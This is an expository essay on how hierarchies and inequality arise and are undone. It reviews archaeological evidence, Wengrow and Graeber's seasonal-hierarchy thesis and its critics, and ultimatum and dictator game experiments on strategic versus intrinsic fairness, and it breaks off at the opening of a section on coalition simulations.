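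Part of the link between governance and inequality may come from how the experts scored governance. A palace could count as a sign of autocracy and, because it is a very large house, also raise the Gini. A society with "collective" governance was also not necessarily egalitarian. Athenian citizens shared power among themselves, but they excluded women from politics and owned slaves.

Feinman and colleagues explain the difference by where rulers got their wealth. Collective governments relied heavily on the labour of ordinary people, which gave those people leverage. Rulers could get rich from herds, metals and trade routes with much less help, and the most unequal centres were mostly in regions that had herd animals and metals. Feinman and colleagues think these resources helped rulers concentrate wealth where institutions failed to stop them, but did not create autocracy.

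Iron may have shifted leverage the other way. Kohler and colleagues found that places with iron smelting had lower inequality, after allowing for other factors. Cheap iron tools could have helped poor farmers produce more. Iron weapons were also cheaper than bronze ones, so rulers could equip much larger armies, and the soldiers they now needed could bargain for a larger share. The parity view would predict this second effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the first 1,500 years after farming became common, however, iron was associated with higher inequality, perhaps because it was still too rare to help most people.

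The two research teams overlap and use the same houses. Feinman and colleagues emphasise that larger populations and taller hierarchies made great inequality possible but not certain, while Kohler and colleagues stress that inequality rose over thousands of years on several continents, too widely to be a series of local accidents. The data support both points, since the average Gini and the spread around it increased together.

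Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended but rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined, so even the collapse of a state had no consistent effect on it. Some smaller societies were more hierarchical in some seasons than in others. Scarce land and large political systems made great inequality likely but not inevitable. The cities that limited it may have done so because their people valued equality or because their rulers depended on the people, and archaeologists cannot tell which from house floors alone.

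## Hierarchies that came and went, from burials, monuments and seasonal customs

A hierarchy that lasted only a few months a year would hardly show in the size of houses. The archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber think such hierarchies were common in Ice Age Europe. Boehm and many other evolutionary researchers assume that people lived as equals until about twelve thousand years ago, but prehistorians keep finding lavish graves and large buildings that are much older. *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* (Wengrow and Graeber, 2015) starts from this disagreement and suggests that people deliberately set up hierarchies in one season and took them apart in the next. Wengrow and Graeber extended the argument in a popular book, *The Dawn of Everything* (2021).

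Wengrow and Graeber also argue against Boehm from his own view that early humans had great political skill. They find it odd that people so skilled would have kept to one arrangement for thousands of generations.

### Graves and mammoth-bone houses

At Sungir in Russia, between 30,000 and 26,000 years ago, people buried two children beside large lances of straightened mammoth tusk. Thousands of ivory beads decorated the clothing of the dead at the site, and archaeologists estimate that the beads alone took some 10,000 hours to make. Children are too young to have earned a high position, so many archaeologists concluded that these two had inherited one. But the beads do not prove that anyone had the power to command this labour, because twenty people working five hours a day could have made them in 100 days.

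Wengrow and Graeber consider hereditary rank the least likely explanation of the rich Ice Age graves. A remarkable number of the dead had unusual bodies. One of the Sungir children had a congenital deformity, as did a young person at Dolní Věstonice in Moravia, and the dead in two Italian caves included a person with dwarfism and an extremely tall person. A ruling family would be unlikely to have had so many such members, although intermarriage might have made congenital disorders more common. Burial was also rare, and people usually stripped the flesh from corpses and kept or reused the bones. They often tied up the bodies they did bury, or weighed them down with stones or mammoth bones. The mourners may have both honoured and feared these people, who need not have held power while alive.

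The evidence for seasonal gatherings is better. Growth marks in animal teeth show when hunters killed their prey, and many large sites lie where herds crossed rivers or passed through valleys. In Moravia, sizeable groups seem to have gathered between early autumn and spring. Between 18,000 and 12,000 years ago, people between Kraków and Kiev built round houses with frames of mammoth bone and tusk. Their cold-weather camps had more ornaments and traded goods than their warm-weather ones, and some had fixed storage.

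Graves and monuments cluster at these gathering places, but teeth and bones cannot show whether anyone gave orders there or stopped giving them when the camp broke up. Wengrow and Graeber rely on parallels with recent peoples to argue that authority was seasonal.

### Göbekli Tepe after new excavations

Hunter-gatherers built Göbekli Tepe, a hilltop site in southeast Turkey, around 9000 BC. They carved stone pillars, some over five metres tall, and set them in walled enclosures. People can coordinate a large project without obeying a permanent ruler, so the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson were wrong to infer in 2009 that the builders must have had a complex hierarchy.

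Wengrow and Graeber linked the construction to the yearly arrival of gazelle herds. They thought the builders soon filled in each enclosure with the remains of feasts, and described the result as "hierarchies raised to the sky, only to be swiftly torn down again".

Later excavations have weakened this reading. Klaus Schmidt, who led the early work, believed nobody had ever lived at the site, according to Archaeology's *Last Stand of the Hunter-Gatherers?* One reason was that excavators had found no houses (Clare 2020, *Göbekli Tepe, Turkey*). The German Archaeological Institute now reports clear evidence of domestic activity and signs of a permanent settlement. Popular Archaeology's *Is Türkiye's Megalithic Archaeological Site Göbeklitepe a Temple?* calls it debatable whether people filled the enclosures on purpose, and notes that ordinary dwellings were full of similar material. Permanent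 residents could still have held seasonal feasts under temporary leaders, but there is little direct evidence at the site that anyone dismantled a hierarchy.

### Peoples with two political seasons

The ethnographic cases come mostly from studies that anthropologists published before 1950.

| People | Season of stronger authority | Season of weaker authority |
|---|---|---|
| Inuit | Summer, in small groups under a male elder | Winter, in large communal houses |
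| Nambikwara (Brazil) | Dry season, in small foraging bands | Rainy season, in villages of several hundred |
| Cheyenne and Lakota (Great Plains) | Late summer, in large camps | Most of the year, in scattered families |
| Kwakiutl (Northwest Coast) | Winter, in large settlements | Summer, in smaller clan groups |

Authority was stronger in the larger groups in two cases and in the smaller groups in the other two, so group size alone cannot explain how strong it was. Among the Inuit, a father could coerce his sons in summer, and people marked their hunting weapons as private property. In the winter houses, leaders had to persuade, and people won respect by being generous. A Nambikwara chief guided his band through the hungry dry season. If he did this well, more people chose to settle with him in the rainy season, when he acted mainly as a mediator.

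The Plains case stands out for how harsh the authority was. When the Cheyenne and Lakota gathered to hunt buffalo, one hunter who set off early could scare away the herd. A police force confiscated the meat of anyone who hunted secretly, whipped him and destroyed his property, and killed him if he resisted. In a murder case, the same organization could only try to persuade people. Clans or warrior societies took turns policing, so the officers of one year were subject to another group's policing the next, which gave even those who cared nothing for fairness a reason for restraint.

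These cases show that people can switch, but not how common switching was, because Wengrow and Graeber chose groups known for marked seasonal change. The Nambikwara example is also disputed. Paul Aspelin, who did fieldwork among the Nambikwara some thirty years after Claude Lévi-Strauss, found that their activities in the two seasons overlapped considerably. Lévi-Strauss replied that missionaries had confirmed the earlier accounts, and that new roads and airfields might have changed how people moved. The Kwakiutl hierarchy relaxed in summer but did not disappear, since clans remained ranked.

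### Rich coasts and diverse histories

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, also reject the idea of a uniformly egalitarian Ice Age, but they explain the variety mainly by food. They argue that foragers tend to settle, live in larger groups and become less equal where food is dense and reliable.

Singh and Glowacki list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions of the world and record inequality in 17 of them. The most unequal were the Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly on fish and other aquatic foods, yet had a hereditary ruler who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. Singh and Glowacki give three possible reasons why abundant food leads to inequality. People living close together need someone to settle disputes, groups that fight over good places need war leaders, and those who control the best places can demand service from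 people with poor alternatives.

Only five of the 34 examples began before the Ice Age ended about 11,700 years ago, and Singh and Glowacki record inequality in just two of those, so their case for much older hierarchies is an inference. People were systematically collecting shellfish in southern Africa by about 160,000 years ago, and at 27 African sites from between 130,000 and 40,000 years ago, people used the kinds of food that support settled life today. Some of these people may have lived in unequal societies too. But half of Singh and Glowacki's settled examples have no recorded inequality, so the use of these foods is weak evidence of inequality.

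The best evidence may be under water, because the sea is now about 120 metres higher than at the coldest point of the last Ice Age. This is a fair explanation for missing coastal villages, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. In the political theorists' exchange *Material conditions and human freedom* (Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues, 2024), Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall object that archaeologists have searched older sites for nearly two centuries and have found evidence of small, mobile groups that shared food, but no clear signs of great inequality before the last part of the Ice Age.

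Even if unequal societies were rare, they could have held many people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal-sized patches of land. In 499 of them, foragers live at !Kung densities of 10 to 16 people per 100 square kilometres. The last has 2,500 people per 100 square kilometres, like the most crowded foragers of New Guinea, and holds between 24% and 33% of the whole population. If the Ice Age was anything like this, natural selection could have favoured people who sought dominance when they had the chance. That would weaken Boehm's suggestion that long ages of levelling bred altruism into humans, since many of our ancestors would have lived where levelling failed.

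Singh and Glowacki give another reason to doubt that the !Kung are a good guide to the past. They cite a 1928 report that !Kung leaders had considerable influence, and they think this influence declined as Tswana headmen took control of the land. Some of the equality that Lee saw in the 1960s may therefore have been recent.

### Neighbours who rejected slavery

The Pacific coast of North America offers a way to test whether ecology or political choice better explains slavery. The peoples of the Northwest Coast kept slaves, while their neighbours in northwestern California, including the Yurok, rejected slavery, although both had plenty of food. Wengrow and Graeber argue that the Californians consciously defined themselves in opposition to the slave-owners to the north. They told stories that warned against living off other people's labour, and their chiefs gained status by hauling canoes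 and building fish weirs, work that would have disgraced a northern chief.

The anthropologists Eric Alden Smith and Brian Codding instead explained differences in hierarchy along the coast by how food was distributed. Salmon runs are easier to monopolize than acorns scattered through a forest. In the exchange that Rossi and colleagues published, Wengrow objects that Smith and Codding's index of hierarchy already includes unequal access to food, making the argument partly circular. He accepts that the food differed but doubts that this can explain why some societies practiced slavery and others rejected it.

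If Wengrow is right, powerful Californians gave up a profitable kind of domination at least partly because they thought it wrong. The convergence view depends on examples like this. But the neighboring slave-owners were just as intelligent and knew about the alternative, so intelligence did not determine whether a society kept slaves.

### How people got stuck

Graeber and Wengrow write that humans spent most of the last 40,000 years moving between different forms of social organization. The historian Walter Scheidel, one of their book's harshest critics, calls this "not impossible, but surely impossible to know" in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022). He also uses their argument against them, suggesting that people who had obeyed a police force every summer might have found it easier to accept one all year.

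In *Early Cities in The Dawn of Everything*, the archaeologist Michael E. Smith (2022) objects to how the book uses parallels. He points out that it supports the idea of equality in huge prehistoric settlements in Ukraine with a single modern example, a group of Basque villages. The Basque villagers imagine their community as a circle of equal households, but their villages are scattered, while the Ukrainian sites have a circular plan. Smith concludes only that the comparison is not evidence for or against equality in the Ukrainian settlements.

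A larger gap in the book is how people lost their flexibility. Wengrow and Graeber ended their 2015 article by calling it a riddle that people ever let inequality become permanent, and The Raven's *An archeology for a better future* criticizes the book for never explaining how people "got stuck". Scheidel thinks material conditions explain much of it, because population growth left people with fewer places to go and farmers could not easily take their buildings, seed and stored food with them. About two thousand years ago, up to three quarters of all people lived in four Eurasian empires.

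Cahokia, a city of perhaps 15,000 people in what is now Illinois, arose in the eleventh century with a powerful elite and mass killings, and people had abandoned it by the end of the fourteenth. Graeber and Wengrow interpret this as a deliberate rejection of rulers that shaped later politics in the region. Scheidel points out that eastern North America was thinly populated, so people could leave, and that would-be rulers could not pursue them on horseback. The explanations are compatible, since people can hate a ruler long before they are able to leave.

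Wengrow, replying after Graeber's death in 2020, denies that he and Graeber ignored material conditions. He says they accept Boehm's account of how people resist bullies and reject only Boehm's assumption that everyone was egalitarian before farming. Their book describes three basic freedoms: to move away, to disobey and to reorganize society. Widerquist and McCall reply that these freedoms are easy for a few dozen nomads to use, but much harder for thousands of people who depend on stored fish from one yearly salmon run.

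Wengrow answers that small groups are not always free, because the worst losses of freedom began in households, between men and women or masters and servants. He also objects to treating modern states as the natural end of a long development, since they spread largely by conquest and colonialism. This is a good argument against inevitability, but it does not support the convergence view, because conquered peoples lost their freedom to someone stronger, however well they had governed themselves.

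The dispute has changed little since. DeLong dismissed the book as "speculative nonfiction" in *after the last david graeber* (December 2025), but he relied on Scheidel's 2022 review and added no new evidence.

### Teotihuacan's apartments

Cities are a harder test of whether hierarchies can be reversed, because their residents do not scatter every autumn. Smith uses the Burning Man festival in the United States to show how crowding can lead to formal planning and enforcement. Its founders favoured self-reliance and few rules. By 1996, however, 8,000 people were camping at more than three times the density of Manhattan, and the organizers introduced a planned layout and teams to enforce the rules. But the festival still breaks up each year, much as the Plains camps did.

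Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, had about 100,000 residents in the first half of the first millennium AD. Its early history looks autocratic, with enormous pyramids and ritual mass killings. Around AD 300, or perhaps earlier, pyramid construction stopped and someone desecrated the most elaborate temple. Builders then put up well-made stone apartment compounds for most of the population. The new arrangement lasted several centuries.

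Graeber and Wengrow see this as a turn away from authoritarian rule. Smith says that many specialists agree the city was unusually collective, but that the book leaves out archaeologists who argue for a more autocratic government. Scheidel thinks government without a king is more likely than not, since the city may have had no palaces. Nobody knows whether priests controlled the whole city, about twenty local temple complexes shared power, or it was run some other way.

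Teotihuacan is a case of levelling on a huge scale if residents joined forces to overthrow a ruler and stop another from replacing him. But a rival faction could also have damaged the temple and then provided good housing to win support. Either way, whoever governed seems to have needed the goodwill of ordinary residents, perhaps because the city depended on their labour. The apartments show how people lived, but they are only indirect evidence of whether residents could refuse an order.

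### What it takes to undo a hierarchy

Plains police could not easily turn their summer authority into permanent rule. When the camps broke up, the police no longer had a large group to command, and families could feed themselves without them. No chief seems to have controlled enough stored food to keep armed men together all year. The Kwakiutl, by contrast, lived on a coast where people stored large amounts of salmon, and they kept their ranks through the summer. Some of the mammoth hunters' winter camps had stored food too, so their hierarchies, if they had any, may also have been hard to undo completely.

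Most of this evidence favours the parity view. The Cheyenne accepted different amounts of force from one another in different seasons, which a difference in intelligence cannot explain. Hierarchy was easiest to reverse where people could leave and still feed themselves, and where nobody could pay an army from stores that others needed.

But the conditions do not fully explain why the police rotated. Someone had to think of the idea and persuade the clan or warrior society in charge to hand over the job. The Plains peoples understood the danger of coercive power and planned for it while no group was yet strong enough to refuse its turn to obey.

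## Fairness in ultimatum and dictator games

The restraint of the Plains police could have been strategic or intrinsic. Economists use two games to distinguish strategic from intrinsic fairness. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the first player divides the money and the second has no say. The players are usually strangers who play once and never learn each other's identity.

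In the ultimatum game, the disagreement point, or what each player gets if bargaining fails, is zero for both. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 loses $2 but costs the proposer $8, which gives the responder a lot of leverage despite having no other power. A proposer might therefore offer $4 out of kindness or because the responder may refuse less. The recipient in a dictator game can't refuse, so has no leverage. If similar people play both games, the drop in giving from the ultimatum game to the dictator game roughly measures strategic fairness. What dictators still give seems to reflect intrinsic fairness, though several experiments cast doubt on that.

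### What people offer

If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer the smallest one possible. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze tested this in 1982 with a few German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37% of the money, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When experienced players played a week later, the average fell to 32%, only 2 proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

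Proposers in later experiments were a little more generous. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered an average of 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) note that almost nobody offers more than half, and that only about 3% of the offers they reviewed were below 20%.

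Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games under the same conditions. When playing for real money, proposers offered significantly more than dictators gave, so the researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain ultimatum offers. Doubling the sum made no difference. Dictators gave roughly a fifth of the money on average. About 20% gave nothing, another 20% gave half, and the rest gave amounts in between.

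In Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 28%, so those who gave anything gave more than 40% on average. Subtracting the 28% average from an ultimatum offer of 40% suggests that the power to refuse adds only about 12 percentage points, and that proposers would still give most of what they offer without it. But this conclusion depends on treating every dollar a dictator gives as a sign of concern for the recipient, and dictators may also worry about what the experimenter thinks or about seeing themselves as mean.

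### Envy and guilt in an equation

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the player's satisfaction is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. The first is the displeasure of having less than the other player, weighted by α, often called the envy weight. The second is the displeasure of having more, weighted by β, the guilt weight. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw money away just to reduce their lead.

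Suppose a responder with an envy weight of 1 is offered part of a $10 pot. An offer of $3 leaves the proposer with $7, so accepting is worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 to the responder. Refusing is worth 0 because both players then get nothing, so the responder refuses. Accepting $4 is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, so the responder accepts. The break-even offer is $3.33, a third of the pot. In general, a responder with envy weight α refuses any share below α / (1 + 2α), which approaches a half as α increases but never reaches it.

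A dictator with a guilt weight (β) of 0.3 gives nothing, because giving away a dollar narrows the gap between the players by two dollars and relieves only 0.6 dollars' worth of guilt. Only if β is above one half does giving a dollar relieve more than a dollar's worth of guilt, and he then keeps giving until the shares are equal. In an ultimatum game against the responder with an envy weight of 1, the same player with a guilt weight of 0.3 will offer $3.33, because the responder can reject a lower offer.

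Real proposers don't know what kind of responder they face. Fehr and Schmidt estimated the mix of responders from earlier ultimatum experiments, and we can use their estimate to calculate how much of $10 a completely selfish proposer should offer.

| Envy weight | Proportion of responders | Smallest share they accept | Proposer's average earnings from offering that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Almost nothing | $3.00 |
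| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | $4.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | $6.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | $5.56 |

A selfish proposer who cares nothing about the responder still does best by offering a third of the money. Nine in ten responders accept that offer, and raising it enough to win over the last tenth would cost him more than he would gain. Proposers who give guilt some weight, but less than one half, may offer up to four ninths, and those who give it more weight offer half.

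Fehr and Schmidt assign about 40% of people a guilt parameter above one-half. Their formula predicts that these people give half the money as dictators and the other 60% give nothing. The predicted average gift of 20% is close to what Forsythe and colleagues found, but most real players gave something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that each extra dollar of advantage may cause more guilt than the last. This change fixes the problem, but the resulting formula can fit almost any gift up to half.

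### When the weak compete with one another

A single responder's refusal is powerful because nobody else can accept instead. Güth and two colleagues removed this advantage in 1997 by having one proposer face several responders. If more than one accepted, a random draw decided who got the offer. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had dropped to 15%.

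Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this requires no change in anyone's sense of fairness. Refusing a low offer no longer prevents an unequal outcome, because another responder can accept it. A single responder with no envy is enough to take away the others' bargaining power. If 30% of people have no envy, a random group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7⁵).

Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the reverse experiment in four countries, with nine proposers competing for one responder. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost all the money. Proposers and responders had divided it far more evenly in ordinary ultimatum games in the same countries. The difference can be explained without assuming that the players became greedier or kinder, because the responder no longer needed any particular proposer, while each proposer still needed the responder. Landless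 workers competing for a place on a landowner's fields would be in much the same position as responders who have to compete.

Punishment can help a group cooperate. In a public goods game, players choose how much of their money to put into a common fund. In a typical four-player version, each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to every player, so the group gains a dollar but the contributor loses 50 cents. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players spend money to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, one player who is angry enough at freeloaders can keep a whole group of selfish people contributing. This looks a lot like levelling, which also depends on the punisher being able to hurt the offender without losing too much.

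### Refusing when it hurts only oneself

In the impunity game, the responder can reject the offer, but the proposer keeps his share anyway. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used it in 1995 with proposers who chose between an equal and an unequal split. With no punishment to fear, the proposers almost always chose the unequal one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people in an ultimatum game offer half because they like equal shares.

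Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that 60–70% of responders refused unfair offers in an ultimatum game, and 30–40% refused them in an impunity game, where the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses. Responders in the impunity game did so even when the proposer would never find out. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain these refusals, because accepting $2 out of $10 leaves the responder $6 behind and refusing leaves him $8 behind. These people seem to refuse from anger or self-respect. Refusing costs them money in the impunity game, but the same temperament is useful when refusal also harms the proposer, because he has to take seriously a threat from someone who would lose money to carry it out.

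### Letting dictators take

In a standard dictator game, keeping everything is the most selfish thing a player can do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 that he could share. In some versions he could also take money from the other player, so keeping everything was no longer the most selfish option.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
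|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Someone who gives because he dislikes having more than the other player should give the same amount whether or not he could have taken a dollar instead. But adding that option to List's dictator game halved the share of players who gave. List thinks the available choices change what people believe others expect of them. Keeping all $5 feels rude when a researcher hands it over and asks whether the player would like to share, but it feels decent enough when the player could also have taken money from the other person.

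Bardsley (2007), in *Dictator game giving*, had already run a similar experiment and concluded, more harshly, that the generosity may be largely an artefact of players guessing what the experimenter wants. The effect of a taking option extends beyond students playing with windfalls. In a Danish experiment where players first earned their money, the option reduced the proportion of givers from about 75% to about 35%. Engel's meta-analysis had found no significant effect of allowing dictators to take, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked it in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduced giving. Engel's other results held up.

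In List's last group, the most relevant one to the question of power, players first sorted mail for a charity for half an hour, earning the dictators $10 and the others $5. Hardly any dictator gave anything, but 66% neither gave nor took, although they could have taken all of a stranger's $5 without penalty. The median dictator with unearned money had taken $4.50. When recipients had no way to retaliate, respect for earned money held up much better than generosity did.

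Respect for what people have earned also protects inequality. In 2002, Todd Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money in a quiz and ran the game so that even the experimenters could not tell who gave what. More than nine in ten dictators gave nothing. A !Kung hunter has also earned the kudu he kills, but his neighbours demand a share and he has to go on living with them.

### Choosing not to know

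Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators an excuse to choose selfishly by letting them avoid learning how their choice affected the other person. Option A paid the dictator $6 and option B paid $5. In the ordinary version, dictators knew that A gave the other person $1 and B gave that person $5. In the hidden version, there was an even chance that the other person's payoffs were swapped, which would make A better for both. Dictators could find out whether they were swapped by clicking a button, for free.

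Forty-four percent of dictators chose without clicking to find out the stranger's payoff, although anyone who would give up $1 so that a stranger could have $4 more should want to know it. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the ordinary game because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others".

Researchers have repeated this experiment many times. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) got the same result when not even the experimenters could link choices to players. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) in 14 studies stayed ignorant, though the figure ranged from 16% to 73%. Far fewer people stay ignorant if they have to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still if the screen reveals the payoffs unless they decline. Some participants who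 never click to reveal the payoffs may not be paying attention.

The effect on behaviour is smaller than these percentages might suggest. In *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis with 6,531 participants, Vu and colleagues (2023) found that the chance to avoid information reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Many people look at the information and then choose the generous option.

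Wanting to think well of oneself is arguably a form of intrinsic fairness, since it restrains a person whom nobody else can punish. But it is a weak form, because it depends on the person noticing the harm. A ruler whose officials keep bad news from him can always avoid noticing, as a player in the dictator game can by not clicking the button.

### Casino chips and lost envelopes

Nearly all dictators know that they are in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes an experiment that Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran in Las Vegas in 2013, in which some of the dictators did not know. A stranger hurrying to the airport gave someone waiting alone at a bus stop $20 in casino chips. Another man, also secretly part of the experiment, stood nearby talking on his phone. Some of the recipients were also told that they could split the chips with him however they liked.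 None of the 60 people gave him any chips. People at the same kind of bus stop who knew they were in a study shared much more.

Being watched may not explain all dictator giving. In a comment at Decision Science News (2013), Guido Biele objected that a laboratory recipient has also turned up for the experiment, whereas the man at the bus stop was a passer-by with no particular claim to the chips. The man was also on the phone, so sharing meant interrupting him.

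Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, found a large degree of pro-social behaviour among people who did not know they were in an experiment. In this kind of test, a household receives a transparent envelope of cash, apparently misdelivered, and can pass it on or keep it. Passing it on is closer to honesty than to generosity, since the money belongs to somebody else. The two field results are therefore compatible, and they match the difference between giving and not taking that List found in the laboratory.

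### What remains under anonymity

Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues designed a dictator game in 1994 in which players put money in sealed envelopes so that nobody, including the experimenters, could tell how much each player had given. Nearly two thirds gave nothing. The rest gave something to a person they would never meet, who would not know whom to thank or blame. Strategic fairness can hardly explain those gifts, though habit might.

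Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman used a similar procedure in 1996, but the recipient was either an anonymous student or the Red Cross. Average giving was about 10% to the student and about 30% to the Red Cross. The Red Cross had no more power over the dictators than the student did, so the increase is good evidence that some people care about how their money is used. It is less clear evidence that they prefer equal shares, because players gave according to how much they thought the recipient needed or deserved the money.

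This distinction matters for the convergence view. Compassion for the needy could stop a powerful party from letting the weak starve without making it give up any control, and many kings have given alms while continuing to rule.

### The Hadza and other small societies

Most of these experiments used students in rich countries. Starting in the late 1990s, Joseph Henrich led a group of anthropologists and economists who ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga refused only one of 21 offers, so their low offers were sensible. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

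The Hadza, whose equality Woodburn described, were not generous when Frank Marlowe ran the games with them. Their ultimatum offers averaged 33% of the stake, and they refused 24% of offers. The average offer was 27% in small camps and 40% in the largest. In the dictator game, they gave only about 20%.

These results make sense if Hadza sharing is largely demand sharing. In the game, nobody knew who had the money, so nobody could ask for some, and people who could quietly keep it often did. The refusals also fit, since the Hadza were willing to lose money to punish a stingy proposer. An egalitarian society evidently doesn't require people who are unusually generous in private.

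In a second round of experiments, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues found that average dictator gifts ranged from 26% among the Hadza to 47% in rural Missouri. People gave more where they bought more of their food and where they belonged to a world religion. They think that markets and large religions spread norms of fairness toward strangers. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) notes that exposure to markets is associated with higher offers in both the ultimatum and dictator games, so the earlier results do not show whether market exposure increases or decreases the share of an offer motivated by fairness.

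Differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain these results, as there is no reason to think that Missourians understand a division of money better than the Hadza do. How fairly people treat an anonymous stranger seems to depend heavily on what they have learned from the people around them.

The games may not measure everyday generosity. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, found that Tsimane people in Bolivia who gave more in the games did not reliably share more food, do more communal work or contribute more to a feast. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner, however, found that students who gave more as dictators were more likely to return a misdirected envelope of cash.

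### Chimpanzees rarely refuse

In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave 11 chimpanzees a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins that the experimenters had already divided, and pulled one halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, and both could eat, or leave it, and neither could. Given a choice between five raisins each and a split of eight to two in their own favour, proposers mostly chose the unequal split. Responders almost never refused the two raisins. They often left the tray alone when it held nothing for them, which suggests they understood the task.

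Darby Proctor and colleagues, including Frans de Waal, reported a different result in 2013. Their chimpanzees chose between two tokens, one that could be exchanged for equal rewards and another that gave the chooser more. They mostly chose the unequal token when their partner was passive, but chose the equal one more often when the partner had to help by handing the token in. Young children showed the same pattern.

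Jensen and colleagues objected that no responder, ape or child, refused an offer. The proposers therefore had no refusals to learn from, and it is unclear whether the responders knew they could refuse. The objection is hard to dismiss because the experiment included only six chimpanzees. In 2012, Ingrid Kaiser and colleagues had found that bonobos, like chimpanzees, accepted almost any offer above zero, even if the proposer had stolen the rest from them.

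If Proctor is right, chimpanzees share more when they need their partner's help, which is strategic fairness. If Jensen is right, they don't show even strategic fairness in these games. Neither result is evidence of intrinsic fairness. Chimpanzees differ most clearly from humans as responders, because many people will give up their own share to punish a low offer and chimpanzees seem not to. Levelling requires the same willingness to lose something to stop a greedy individual, so this willingness may matter more to human equality than the proposer's kindness.

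### Small stakes and strangers

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people online to divide £1. Some received real money, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and others knew the money was imaginary. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups. People may be honest about how much they would give, or £1 may be too little to test their generosity.

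Higher stakes usually have little effect on what players offer. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Lisa Cameron in Indonesia, in which players bargained over the equivalent of three months' income and the usual pattern of offers held. A 2019 meta-analysis by Andrea Larney and colleagues found almost no effect of stakes on ultimatum offers and a small decline in what dictators gave. But when Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes very high in poor Indian villages, responders almost stopped refusing low offers. Refusing a tenth of a small sum gives up little, whereas a poor family may not be able to turn down a tenth of a very large one. Responders can therefore have less bargaining power when the stakes are very high.

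In 2023, Ryan Dwyer and colleagues reported on 200 people who had each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors to spend within three months. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, much of it on people they knew. Those who kept their spending private were about as generous as those who posted about it, although they still had to report it to the researchers.

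Playing these games with strangers probably makes people look less generous than they are. Experimenters use strangers to remove concerns about reputation and revenge, but this also removes affection and shared history. An experiment can't easily restore these without also giving the recipient some leverage, because a friend who feels hurt can end the friendship.

The selfish minority matters more here than the average. In List's experiment with earned money, 13 of 47 dictators took money from a person who could not stop them. If a quarter of people given unchecked power behave like that, a society that often grants such power will soon have a despot.

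The dictators in these games also held power for only a few minutes. They had learned how to treat others among people who could refuse them things, and they went back to those people afterwards. Their fairness in a single anonymous decision may be a habit they formed because they usually needed other people's consent. The games are too short to show how long that habit would last in someone who never needed anyone's consent again.

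## Mathematical models of coalitions against the strong

Researchers can simulate a group through generations of fights, alliances, births and deaths, whereas a dictator game lasts only minutes. They can also set the strength of the group's strongest member exactly. Several have used such simulations to study how selfish individuals of unequal strength could become nearly equal, as human ancestors did on the first side of Knauft's U-shaped curve.

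### From a quarrel to an alliance

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated groups in which each individual has an affinity for every other. Affinity is a number that is positive for friends, negative for enemies and zero at the start. With their standard settings, the same steps repeat thousands of times:

1. Two individuals, picked at random, start a fight.
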